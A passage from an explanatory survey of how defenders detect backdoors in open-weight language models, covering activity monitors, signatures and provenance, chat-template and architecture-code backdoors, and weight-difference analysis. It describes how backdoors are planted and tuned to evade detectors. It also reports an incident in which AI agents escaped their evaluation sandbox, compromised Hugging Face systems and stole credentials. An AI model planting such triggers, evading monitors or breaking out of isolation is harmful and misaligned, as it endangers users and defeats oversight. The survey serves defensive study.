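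Finding such a direction does not give a defender control over the backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal activity while it runs. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knew the trigger would hardly need it. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

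This experiment tested whether steering could disable a backdoor, so it doesn't show that probes fail to detect one. Researchers at Inria in Paris examined detection and control separately in *LLM Forensics* (2026). They studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger makes the model continue English text in French or German. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal activity into many separate features, they found features that distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Some of those features did not control the change of language, but removing others suppressed it.

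*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. In experiments that did not involve backdoors, Hewitt trained a single steering direction that made a model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. An auditor therefore can't assume that a direction has one fixed meaning, such as "about to misbehave".

Finding the trigger for a known payload is even harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, using tools that read and alter a model's internal activity. They recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

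### Monitoring a model in use

An auditor who never finds the trigger can still watch for it while the agent works. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) show why this is difficult with internal activity alone. They took a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to its internal activity. The method separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only ten. Real traffic would contain far fewer, possibly none until the attack.

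Their method takes its directions from the weights instead. They decompose ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made to a table of weights, as

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ,

where the largest σ_i mark the strongest parts of that change. They keep the top 20 directions u_i from each of two tables in every layer. While the model runs, they measure how closely its internal activity lines up with each direction, and they flag a prompt if any of its tokens falls outside the range seen so far.

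Across nine backdoor setups, this method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. False alarms provably become rarer with use. The newest of n ordinary prompts has a 2/n probability of setting a new high or low on any one direction, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after roughly 256,000 prompts, although the measured rates were already that low.

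Anyone using this monitor has to act on the first alarm, because the monitor then widens its normal range to include the new value, and an identical attack could pass the second time. The user also needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to near random on others. An agent runtime can use such a monitor only if its operator runs the model, since a remote service returns text but not internal values.

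### The argument for independent evidence

A model's weights and input determine its internal activity, so whoever trains or edits the weights also shapes that activity. The signatures described above come from studies of backdoors that researchers planted, mostly by fine-tuning. Backdoors planted in other ways may not produce the same signatures.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a backdoor that Microsoft researchers built by changing fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely used. The method involves no retraining, so the model has no poisoned examples to memorise and leak. The first step of Microsoft's earlier scanner would therefore have nothing to extract, and the trigger would be unlikely to appear among the candidates, even if it produced the telltale attention pattern.

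Other backdoors may make a triggered prompt look less suspicious internally. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the trigger gets a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. With the trigger, harmful requests produced internal activity close to that of harmless requests and clearly separate from that of the same requests without the trigger. A probe that looked for harmful content would therefore tend to miss them.

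An attacker may also prepare for a particular detector. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on their Harry Potter model by adding a training penalty for internal activity that differed from the clean anchor's. The penalty weakened the detection signal but also made the backdoor harder to learn, and its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on the version. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but call this analysis preliminary because it covers a single backdoor. But in the version that worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st of 518, just outside the top 5%. That version's backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which might expose it in use. An attacker with thousands of potential victims could still find a backdoor that works half the time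 worthwhile.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper behind the benchmark in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Across the benchmark, some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

Independence also matters when an auditor combines tests. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 models, or about 12%. If a second test also misses 12%, and the two fail for unrelated reasons, a backdoored model passes both about 1.5% of the time. If both depend on the same signature, the second test may catch nothing that the first missed, which would leave the combined miss rate at 12%. An auditor gains most from a second test that an attacker would have to defeat in a different way.

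### The case for using internal activity anyway

Internal activity is often the richest evidence when the attacker has not prepared for such scans. The Harry Potter backdoor barely appeared in 512 generated texts, but comparing internal activity pointed to its topic. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this signal appeared during training before the backdoor worked reliably. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a strong mark on a model's activity, even on random text. By comparing activity on the first few tokens before and after fine-tuning, they could work out what the training had been about. A backdoor is harder to detect this way when its training examples are mixed with thousands of ordinary ones, but many attackers may not take that trouble.

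Evidence from the model's outputs has a similar weakness, since the attacker can also train the outputs to look normal on any test without the trigger. But when the trigger appears, the model has to compute the payload and produce it, so an attacker can't remove every trace from either the activity or the outputs. Internal activity is still worth checking, even though some attackers can disguise it.

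The more important distinction is whether the attacker produced the evidence. Microsoft's scanner uses only the suspect model, while the methods of Haselhorst and colleagues and of Zhong and Raghunathan compare it with another model and so depend on that model being clean. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights. A later uploader could not have altered an auditor's genuine copy of the original, but that copy does not protect against a backdoor planted by the original developer.

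## Establishing what the file is: signatures, lineage and bundled parts

Before auditors can compare a suspect model with the original, they have to know which file is the original and whether the download differs from it. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, announced in Scovetta's (2026) *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", where provenance means where a file came from and who changed it on the way. A company should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that it received the file the maker published, and should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. The guidance's reason is that "no volume of behavioral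 testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

Checking a file's identity before testing its behavior suits backdoors. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored Qwen model behaved normally without its trigger, but a comparison with Alibaba's files would have shown at once that somebody had changed the weights. It would not have shown what the change did, so testing still has to follow. In December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a suite of testing and retraining tools developed with Microsoft (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, 2026).

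### Matching every file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and the smallest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest, so an attacker can't adjust an edited checkpoint until its digest matches the original's.

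The first step is to get the maker's digests, preferably from somewhere other than the download page. Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 digest beside each large file, which helps users detect a damaged download. But if an attacker takes over the uploader's account and replaces the file, the page will show the replacement's digest.

The auditor then hashes every file in the download. Suppose that a maker releases a model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each. That makes 16 gigabytes, which the maker splits into four files and lists, with their digests, in a manifest. An attacker edits the model by the Lazarus method and uploads the result under a similar name. In an 8-billion-weight model, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer and nothing else. If the fourth file holds that layer, the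 auditor sees something like this (the digests are invented and shortened):

| File | Digest in the maker's manifest | Digest of the download |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 of 4 | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Weights, 2 of 4 | a940… | a940… |
| Weights, 3 of 4 | 03bd… | 03bd… |
| Weights, 4 of 4 | e85f… | 19c2… |
| Configuration and tokenizer | 5d77… | 5d77… |

An auditor who spot-checked one weights file at random would have missed the change three times out of four. Benchmarks might not reveal it either. Zeng and colleagues found that another model they edited performed close to the original on tests of mathematics and terminal use. Hashing also detects very small edits. In an attack called BadEngram, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall facts. The changes touched about 0.02% of the parameters, according to Help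 Net Security, but they would still change the digest of any file containing them.

The auditor also has to look for files that the manifest doesn't list. An extra script in the folder doesn't change the digests of the listed files, and it may run when someone starts the model.

### Verifying who signed

An attacker who can replace a weights file may also be able to replace that file's line in the manifest. A digital signature lets users detect this. The maker holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The maker's software computes a signature from the private key and the manifest's digest, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. If the attacker alters a line, the check fails.

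The attacker could still sign the altered manifest with their own key, and the signature would verify. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance whose signature to accept. A tool that reports only "signature valid" does not show who signed the manifest.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a signing format for models. NVIDIA uses it in NGC, its model catalogue, signing each model just before publication. NVIDIA explains that a single signature covers the digests of the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and related files. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases, such as new weights with an old tokenizer, and each would pass its signature check.

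The format lets a company manage keys through its existing certificate system, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore. A self-signed certificate is only as trustworthy as the route by which users receive it. Sigstore is a public service that lets a signer log in with an existing account and get a certificate that expires within minutes. It records signatures in a public log, which a maker can search for signatures that someone else made in its name.

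None of these arrangements helps if the attacker has the maker's key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) makes this point about a related scheme, in which a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised holder of the key or from an attacker who has extracted it from the hardware.

### What the file was made from

The signatures described so far support only the claim that a named party vouches for a file with a given digest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes such integrity claims from provenance claims, which state that a certain process produced the file from certain inputs. An auditor needs provenance claims to learn which base model a fine-tune came from and what its author did to that model.

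Most downloads come with only a model card, which the uploader wrote. Even an accurate publisher's name may not show where the weights came from, because a company can build its model on someone else's. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) suggests that buyers could combine technical verification with a required model bill of materials, an inventory of what went into a model, such as its base, datasets and software. SPDX and CycloneDX, formats that software companies already use for inventories, have fields for models. C2PA, a standard for attaching signed histories to photographs and video, can describe models too. All of these record what the author declares. A signature on the inventory shows who made the declaration, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

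Quantizing, merging and fine-tuning a model all change its digest, just as planting a backdoor would, so checking a modified copy against the maker's manifest can't show whether it has been poisoned. The uploader of a copy may publish a digest too, but a match with it shows only that the download arrived intact.

A user can restore the link to the maker's signed file by making the copy themselves. For a quantized model, this means downloading the maker's full-size weights, verifying the signature and running the conversion tool. The user then knows every step between the signed file and the one the agent loads, and can sign the result for colleagues. They don't need to reproduce a stranger's file exactly, which can be difficult because some quantization methods use a sample of text to decide how to round, and different versions of a tool may write different metadata into the file.

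Merges can also be rebuilt if the user has the recipe and can verify every parent. A user can add an adapter to a signed base, but the signature verifies only the base, and the stranger's changes are all in the adapter. Fine-tunes are the hardest to rebuild because training processes examples in a random order on hardware that may round slightly differently from run to run. Even an honest author with the original data might not get the same weights twice. A user who can't retrain the model has to compare its weights with the declared base or rely on tests of its behaviour.

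The auditor should write down whatever remains unknown. For a typical quantized download, the auditor might record that the file is unsigned, that the uploader named a base and the auditor verified it, that the conversion settings are unknown, and that the bundled template differs from the maker's by twelve lines. Zeng and colleagues recommend asking vendors for the declared base, the modifications and any audit evidence. They also want model hubs to show provenance and audit status before a user can download a checkpoint.

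### Parts that travel with the weights

A model download usually contains more than weights, and an attacker can put a trigger in the other parts without touching a single weight.

The oldest problem is the file format. Many developers have distributed weights in Pickle, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file. The newer safetensors format stores only tables of numbers and their names, so loading a file doesn't run code from it. Hubs scan for malicious Pickle files, but attackers have hidden programs in them anyway, and researchers at the security company F5 Labs told users not to treat repository scanning as a guarantee, Help Net Security reports. A user who accepts only safetensors files avoids this risk without relying on a scanner.

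Chat templates are harder to notice. The template that marks out the turns of a conversation is a small program, and the software runs it on every request. In GGUF, the usual format for quantized models, the template and the weights are in one file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the template and leave the weights alone. If T is the original template and m the conversation, the altered template T′ computes

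T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ,
T′(m) = T(m), otherwise,

where τ is the trigger phrase and π an instruction that the user never sees. The model isn't backdoored in the sense of the earlier examples. It obeys an instruction that appears to come from the operator.

Across eighteen models, the trigger cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on other questions. The altered templates also got models to include the attacker's web addresses more than 80% of the time. In two agent benchmarks with 3,868 test runs, the payload got past every defence against prompt injection that the benchmarks offered. Filters that examine the user's message or a web page miss the instruction because the template adds it later. Weight scans miss it too because it isn't in the weights, and none of Hugging Face's automated scans flagged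 the files.

Template backdoors are still easier to find than backdoors in weights, because templates are readable text. The malicious block took fewer than ten lines, so a reader could overlook it among hundreds, but a line-by-line comparison with the model maker's template would show it immediately. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026. Most files therefore carry a template that many others share, and one that appears in a single repository deserves a closer look. People also change templates to fix faults in tool calling, so a difference isn't proof of an attack. The simplest precaution is to ignore the bundled template and supply the maker's, which common engines such as vLLM allow.

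The same study shows that little of this supply chain is signed. Developers of foundation models usually release full-size weights and leave the quantizing to volunteers. GGUF accounts for about 89.5% of quantized models on Hugging Face. Conventional software has standards for signed records that track a program from build to installation, but Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent guarantee for templates. An NVIDIA signature on an original model therefore gives the user little assurance about a volunteer's GGUF file, unless the user can rebuild that file.

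A third hiding place is the code that defines the model's architecture, meaning the order in which it combines its weights. Engines include this code for common models, but a new design may come with its own Python files, which the user has to permit the engine to run. These files can contain ordinary malware. They can also contain a trigger that operates inside the model's calculations. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, studied models that process both images and text, and altered one layer i so that it computes

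φ̃ᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x) + s·T(x).

Here φᵢ(x) is the layer's normal result for input x, T(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and s is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. Without the trigger, the added term is zero, so the altered model behaves exactly like the original. The backdoor worked in several families of models without any poisoned training data. The numbers in s are stored with the weights, but the condition that activates them is in the code, so someone who examined only the weights would see at most an unexplained list of numbers.

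Briglia and colleagues propose an audit that examines the code bundled with a model as well as its weights. Part of the audit tracks the model's internal activity, which an auditor using only outside evidence would skip. If the engine already supports the architecture, the user can refuse the bundled code and load the weights with the engine's own version, which removes any trigger condition in the bundled code. Exported models need separate inspection because they store the sequence of calculations as a graph in the file, and that graph can contain a trigger condition.

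The checks therefore cover different parts:

| Part | What an attacker can hide in it | Check that can find it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Code that runs on loading | Malware scanner, with gaps | Testing the model's answers |
| Chat template | Trigger phrase and hidden instruction | Comparison with the maker's template | Hugging Face's scans, in the tests by Fogel and colleagues |
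| Architecture code | Trigger condition inside a layer | Code review, or the audit by Briglia and colleagues | Examination of the weights alone |
| Weights | Learned or edited backdoor | Comparison with a signed original | Malware scanner |

A hub's "scanned" label on a model could refer to any one of these rows. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, Microsoft scans the high-visibility models in its Azure AI Foundry catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering, but says that scans cannot catch everything.

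### Checking again at each load

A file that passed every check at download may change later. An uploader can replace a model under the same name, and a runtime that fetches the latest version will load the replacement. Someone with access to the server can also edit the stored copy. Zeng and colleagues argue that operators should treat weights like code, auditing them before deployment and watching for changes afterwards. In practice, the operator fixes the exact version of the repository, stores the approved digests where the agent can't write, and has the runtime check every file against them before each load. Hashing 16 gigabytes takes about a minute on an ordinary machine, a small delay for a long-running service.

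The company OPAQUE has released a stricter scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, as a developer preview. The model's maker encrypts the weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only after the machine proves cryptographically that it is running approved software on approved hardware. Help Net Security describes it as a way to protect the maker's property from customers. The scheme wouldn't show a customer that the weights are clean, but it could make the software that loads them harder to swap. The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence on an ordinary computer, so its 91 passing tests confirm the code's logic but don't test the hardware.

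Files can also change on the hub. Zeng and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation with some safeguards disabled, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws to run code on a data-processing machine. The agents then gained wider privileges and stole credentials.

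Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications hosted on the site). The company was more definite about its own container images and published packages, which it said it had checked and found clean. It was still assessing whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data.

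*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says that Hugging Face published a longer technical report at the end of July, when OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code or build process, and no unauthorised package that reached users. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) cautions that the intruders may still have been able to write such a package. The published findings give no reason to think that anyone altered a hosted model, but they rest on Hugging Face's examination of its own systems, which outsiders can't repeat. Users could check a hosted file themselves if they had stored the model's digests before July or had a signature made outside the hub. Those who relied on the digests on the site had to trust the company's account.

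### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular set of files, and that nobody has changed them since. It therefore rules out a trigger added after signing, but not one that the maker planted or introduced unknowingly by training on poisoned documents.

An employee with write access to the weights is an intermediate case. Zeng and colleagues warn developers of proprietary models about this threat, because an edit to a few neurons before release ends up inside the signed files. Provenance claims can help if the training system automatically signs each checkpoint as it finishes, since the release would no longer match the training record if an employee then edited the last checkpoint. They would not reveal tampering with the training data, because the record would still be consistent.

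Makers can also sign false claims, such as calling a fine-tuned model a plain quantized copy. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests lowering trust in signers who do this. That gives established companies a reason to be careful, but trust can be lowered only after someone discovers the false claim, and an unknown signer can start again under a new name.

Auditors should keep the digests even when they can't vouch for the maker. Two organisations whose files have the same digests are running the same model, so one can use the other's audit if both load the model with the same template and code. If a researcher later finds a trigger in that model, any operator who kept the digests can check within minutes whether an agent has been running on it.

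## Reading the stored weights without running the model

An auditor reading only the weights first has to determine whether there is a trusted base model to compare them with. A fine-tuned model often has one, so the auditor can download the base named in the model card, verify it, and examine only what the fine-tuning changed. An original foundation model usually has none, so the auditor has to look for something unusual among billions of numbers without knowing their earlier values.

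Neither method runs the suspect model, so a payload can't do harm during the check, and the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger.

### Subtracting the base

Fine-tuning usually makes only a small change, ΔW = W − W_ref, to a table of weights. In Khilar's models, an ordinary clean fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size. A model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion such differences, and reading them one at a time would reveal little, but an auditor can calculate what the whole change does to a particular input.

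A model represents each token as a list of numbers, x, and its layers repeatedly multiply such lists by tables of weights. Given the same x, the base model computes W_ref x and the suspect model computes Wx, so fine-tuning has changed the result by ΔWx, where ΔW = W − W_ref. Suppose ΔW has two rows, (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.4). For a token represented by (1, 0), ΔWx is (0, 0), so fine-tuning has not changed the table's output. For a token represented by (0, 1), ΔWx is (0.3, 0.4), so fine-tuning has changed the output by a list of length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

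Subtracting the base model's weights from those of the model being checked cancels out any backdoor already in the base, so the auditor has to establish where the base came from before using it.

Rounding weights to four bits typically changes them by several percent, dozens of times more than the 0.1% that came from fine-tuning. An auditor who subtracts a full-precision base from a four-bit download will therefore see mostly rounding error, and would need the full-precision fine-tune that the download was made from. Khilar trained every model with 32-bit numbers, so these results apply to full-precision checkpoints.

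### Finding a trigger's words in the difference

If a fine-tune taught a model to react to a particular word, the tables that process the word early in the model should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Khilar checks every token in the vocabulary for such an effect. Let x_l(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches layer l. To measure it, the auditor runs the trusted base on each token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results. This takes less than fifteen minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the measurements for every later suspect. The raw score of a token is then

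r_l(k) = average over tables M of ‖ΔW_M x_l(k)‖,

where M runs over the tables in layer l that take the token's representation as input, and the bars stand for the length of the list.

Ranking tokens by this raw score works badly. Khilar computed it for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the score therefore reflects the base model, in which some tokens are sensitive to almost any further training. A high raw score isn't evidence of a backdoor if the token also scores high in every clean fine-tune.

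The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal range. The auditor trains at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base, which need not be for the suspect's task, and computes every token's score for the difference between each pair of them. Five models give ten pairs. If μ_l(k) is a token's average score over these pairs and d_l(k) its standard deviation, the standardised score is

z_l(k) = (r_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / d_l(k).

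In an invented example, a token that scores 9.0 in the suspect and averages 8.8 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has an unremarkable standardised score of 0.5. Another token scores only 2.0, but its standardised score is 10 because it averages 1.0 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. To keep the comparison fair, Khilar measures the suspect's difference from a clean fine-tune of the base instead of from the base itself. In a test on three trigger phrases, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

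The method scores each token at several places in the first nine layers and keeps that token's highest score. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters and returns the highest-scoring token that remains.

Khilar also trained the "Quartz ledger:" model, which answers Quito when the user suggests Quito, to answer correctly after similar phrases, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". This made the search harder, because the model had to learn the combination of words, and a method that only noticed special phrases could have returned "tally" or "Basalt". Khilar's method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

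Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by testing obvious completions. This seems optimistic when the missing word is as hard to guess as "Quartz". Even if the auditor knew where "ledger" belonged in the four-token phrase, the other three tokens could combine in about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ ways. Testing a million combinations a second would take almost four years, which is far less than the 185,000 years needed with all four tokens unknown, but still too long. Reading further down the ranking would probably help more. In an earlier experiment with the trigger "Deployment mode:", fragments of both words ranked first or second in all three training runs.

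### How far the result extends

Khilar fixed every step of the method in writing, then tested it on trigger phrases invented afterwards. The method recovered a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six backdoored models built from Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar reports these separately because that model had learned the underlying task poorly, answering only 57% of the ordinary questions correctly.

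The 14 models contain only six trigger phrases, since Khilar trained several models on each phrase from different random starting points. The repeats show that the result does not depend on one lucky run, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of trigger. All the backdoors had the same payload and question-answering task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, whereas 1% was enough for ProjectDiscovery's smaller model.

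The successful tests all used models with at most half a billion weights, while the agents that Boisvert and colleagues attacked ran on models with up to 32 billion. When Khilar tried the raw score on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th. The standardised score might have done much better, as it did on the small models, but Khilar didn't test it at that size.

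The method reports a word, so it can't report a trigger made entirely of digits and might miss a date such as the one Pallakonda and colleagues used. Triggers without fixed words, such as a formal style or a request in French, may also leave no single token to find.

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is suspicious can flag it when its highest standardised score exceeds a threshold set from clean models. The cruder version of this test wrongly flagged two clean models because Khilar had trained them with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Scaling every model's difference to a typical size before comparing removed both false alarms, and the test still missed no backdoors. This correction matters in practice because an auditor rarely knows how a stranger trained a model.

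Khilar also found that an attacker who knew the statistic could suppress it without weakening the backdoor. The 14 successes therefore show what the method can do against an attacker who has not prepared for it.

### What a recovered token proves

The method finds a trace of the trigger, but not necessarily the weights that make the backdoor work. Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its value in the base model, and the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, the backdoor no longer worked, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. An auditor therefore can't repair a model by restoring the suspicious weights to their base values, and can't assume that a model with a suspicious token still misbehaves.

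Knowing the token was still useful. In six backdoored models, deleting the recovered token from each prompt before running the model reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. In the worst of the six, the backdoor worked 23% of the time.

A clean fine-tune could also teach a model to recognise a special phrase, such as a product name that calls for a certain kind of answer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. For each of their backdoored models, all made from Qwen3.5-4B, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which resembles Khilar's, ranks tokens by how strongly the fine-tune learned to respond to them. It ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked the trigger just as high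 in the control. A high rank therefore shows that the fine-tune learned to respond to a phrase, but whether the phrase causes harm has to be tested separately.

The payload can leave a trace as well. The tables that read a token's representation respond to the trigger, while other tables write the results that eventually determine the model's next word. Petrowitsch and colleagues break ΔW into its strongest parts, as Zhong and Raghunathan did for their monitor, and translate each part into a ranked list of tokens. They do this with a "lens", a single table per layer that approximates what the rest of the model would do to a signal leaving that layer. If u is a direction in which the fine-tune changed layer l and J_l is the lens, the token scores come from

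W_U · norm(J_l u),

where W_U is the model's output table, which turns a final representation into a score for each token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Fitting the lens means running the trusted base, but not the suspect.

A backdoor that makes the model talk about whales should put words like "whale" near the top of the list of tokens. The best version ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, which included a fixed reply, a topic inserted into otherwise normal answers, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. Qwen3.5-4B has 4 billion weights, more than ten times as many as either model in Khilar's main result, so the difference can still contain readable information at that size.

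This compared methods but was not a working detector, because the researchers chose the target word in advance and looked up its rank. A real auditor would receive several lists for every layer, most of them full of harmless words, and would have to notice the one that mattered. The auditor might miss a word like "whale" and could be alarmed by refusal words in a model that has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some apparent detections of this kind disappeared when they compared the suspect model with its control.

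They also built backdoors designed to evade specific detection methods. Comparisons of internal activity or outputs assume that a backdoor changes the model a little even on ordinary text. These comparisons failed on backdoors that left no such trace, though the best weight comparison was mostly unaffected. Weight comparisons assume that subtracting matching weight tables captures the change. When that assumption failed, comparisons of activity and outputs still worked. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor with a trusted base model gains more from comparing both weights and outputs than from refining either comparison alone.

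### Classifying adapters by their shape

Adapters are easier to inspect than full fine-tunes because they contain only the change to the model's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduce each adapter to 20 numbers and train a simple classifier to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. They expected a backdoor to leave a recognisable pattern because it teaches the model one simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. An ordinary fine-tune teaches many things at once, so its change should be spread more evenly.

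To measure this, they use singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the strength of the separate parts that add up to ΔW. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 of them for each table. From each table the researchers compute five numbers:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the share of the strongest part, E = σ₁ / Σσ_j
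- the entropy H = −Σ π_j log π_j, where π_j = σ_j / Σσ_j, which is low when a few parts dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

If a table has four equal singular values, E is 0.25 and H is 1.39. If the values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, E rises to 0.70 and H falls to 0.94. Poisoned adapters tended towards the second pattern. The researchers take the five numbers from each of the four attention tables in a single layer, 20 in all. A logistic regression classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

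The classifier was tested on adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each base model, it separated 50 clean adapters from 50 poisoned ones without error. None of these adapters had been used to train the classifier.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for every base model to achieve this perfect score. Anyone checking adapters for a newly released model would first have to train hundreds of them and choose which attacks to imitate. The test adapters used the same two triggers as the training adapters, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poison rates, from 1% to 5%. The score therefore shows that the classifier recognises new examples of an attack it has seen before, but not how it would handle a backdoor that adds a tool call to an otherwise normal answer, which may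 not be such a simple rule. The researchers also assume that the attacker has not tried to evade the classifier.

The classifiers don't obviously transfer between base models. The most informative single number of the five was the share of the strongest part for Qwen, the kurtosis for Llama and the entropy for Gemma. The attention tables that mattered most also differed. An adapter hub would probably have to maintain a separate classifier for each popular base model.

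### Why the signal may fade in larger models

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests a different detector on larger adapters. The detector uses a single number that measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are distributed among the model's tables. The paper reports the detector's accuracy as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1.00 means perfect separation, and 0.50 is no better than random guessing.

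This number had an AUC of 1.00 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and about 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The paper reports results for 19 measures of this kind on the larger model, and none had an AUC above 0.70. The best caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones.

The paper traces the decline to ordinary variation between training runs. Poisoning shifted the number by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but only about a quarter of it in the larger one, so changing the random starting point of training made more difference there than adding dozens of poisoned examples. The larger model was also easier to backdoor. The attack became reliable with 15 poisoned examples, compared with 23 in the smaller model.

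The thresholds did not transfer between adapter ranks either. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught no poisoned rank-8 adapters and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. This problem is easier to fix, because the auditor can read an adapter's rank from its configuration file and set a separate threshold for each rank.

Neither study tested the 20-number signature on a 7-billion-weight model, so these results don't show that it would fail there. A classifier that combines 20 numbers can pick up patterns that no single number shows. The paper suggests combining several measurements, or subtracting an average over several clean training runs. Subtracting an average is close to Khilar's standardisation, which was designed to remove the same kind of variation. This similarity makes it more important to test Khilar's method on larger models.

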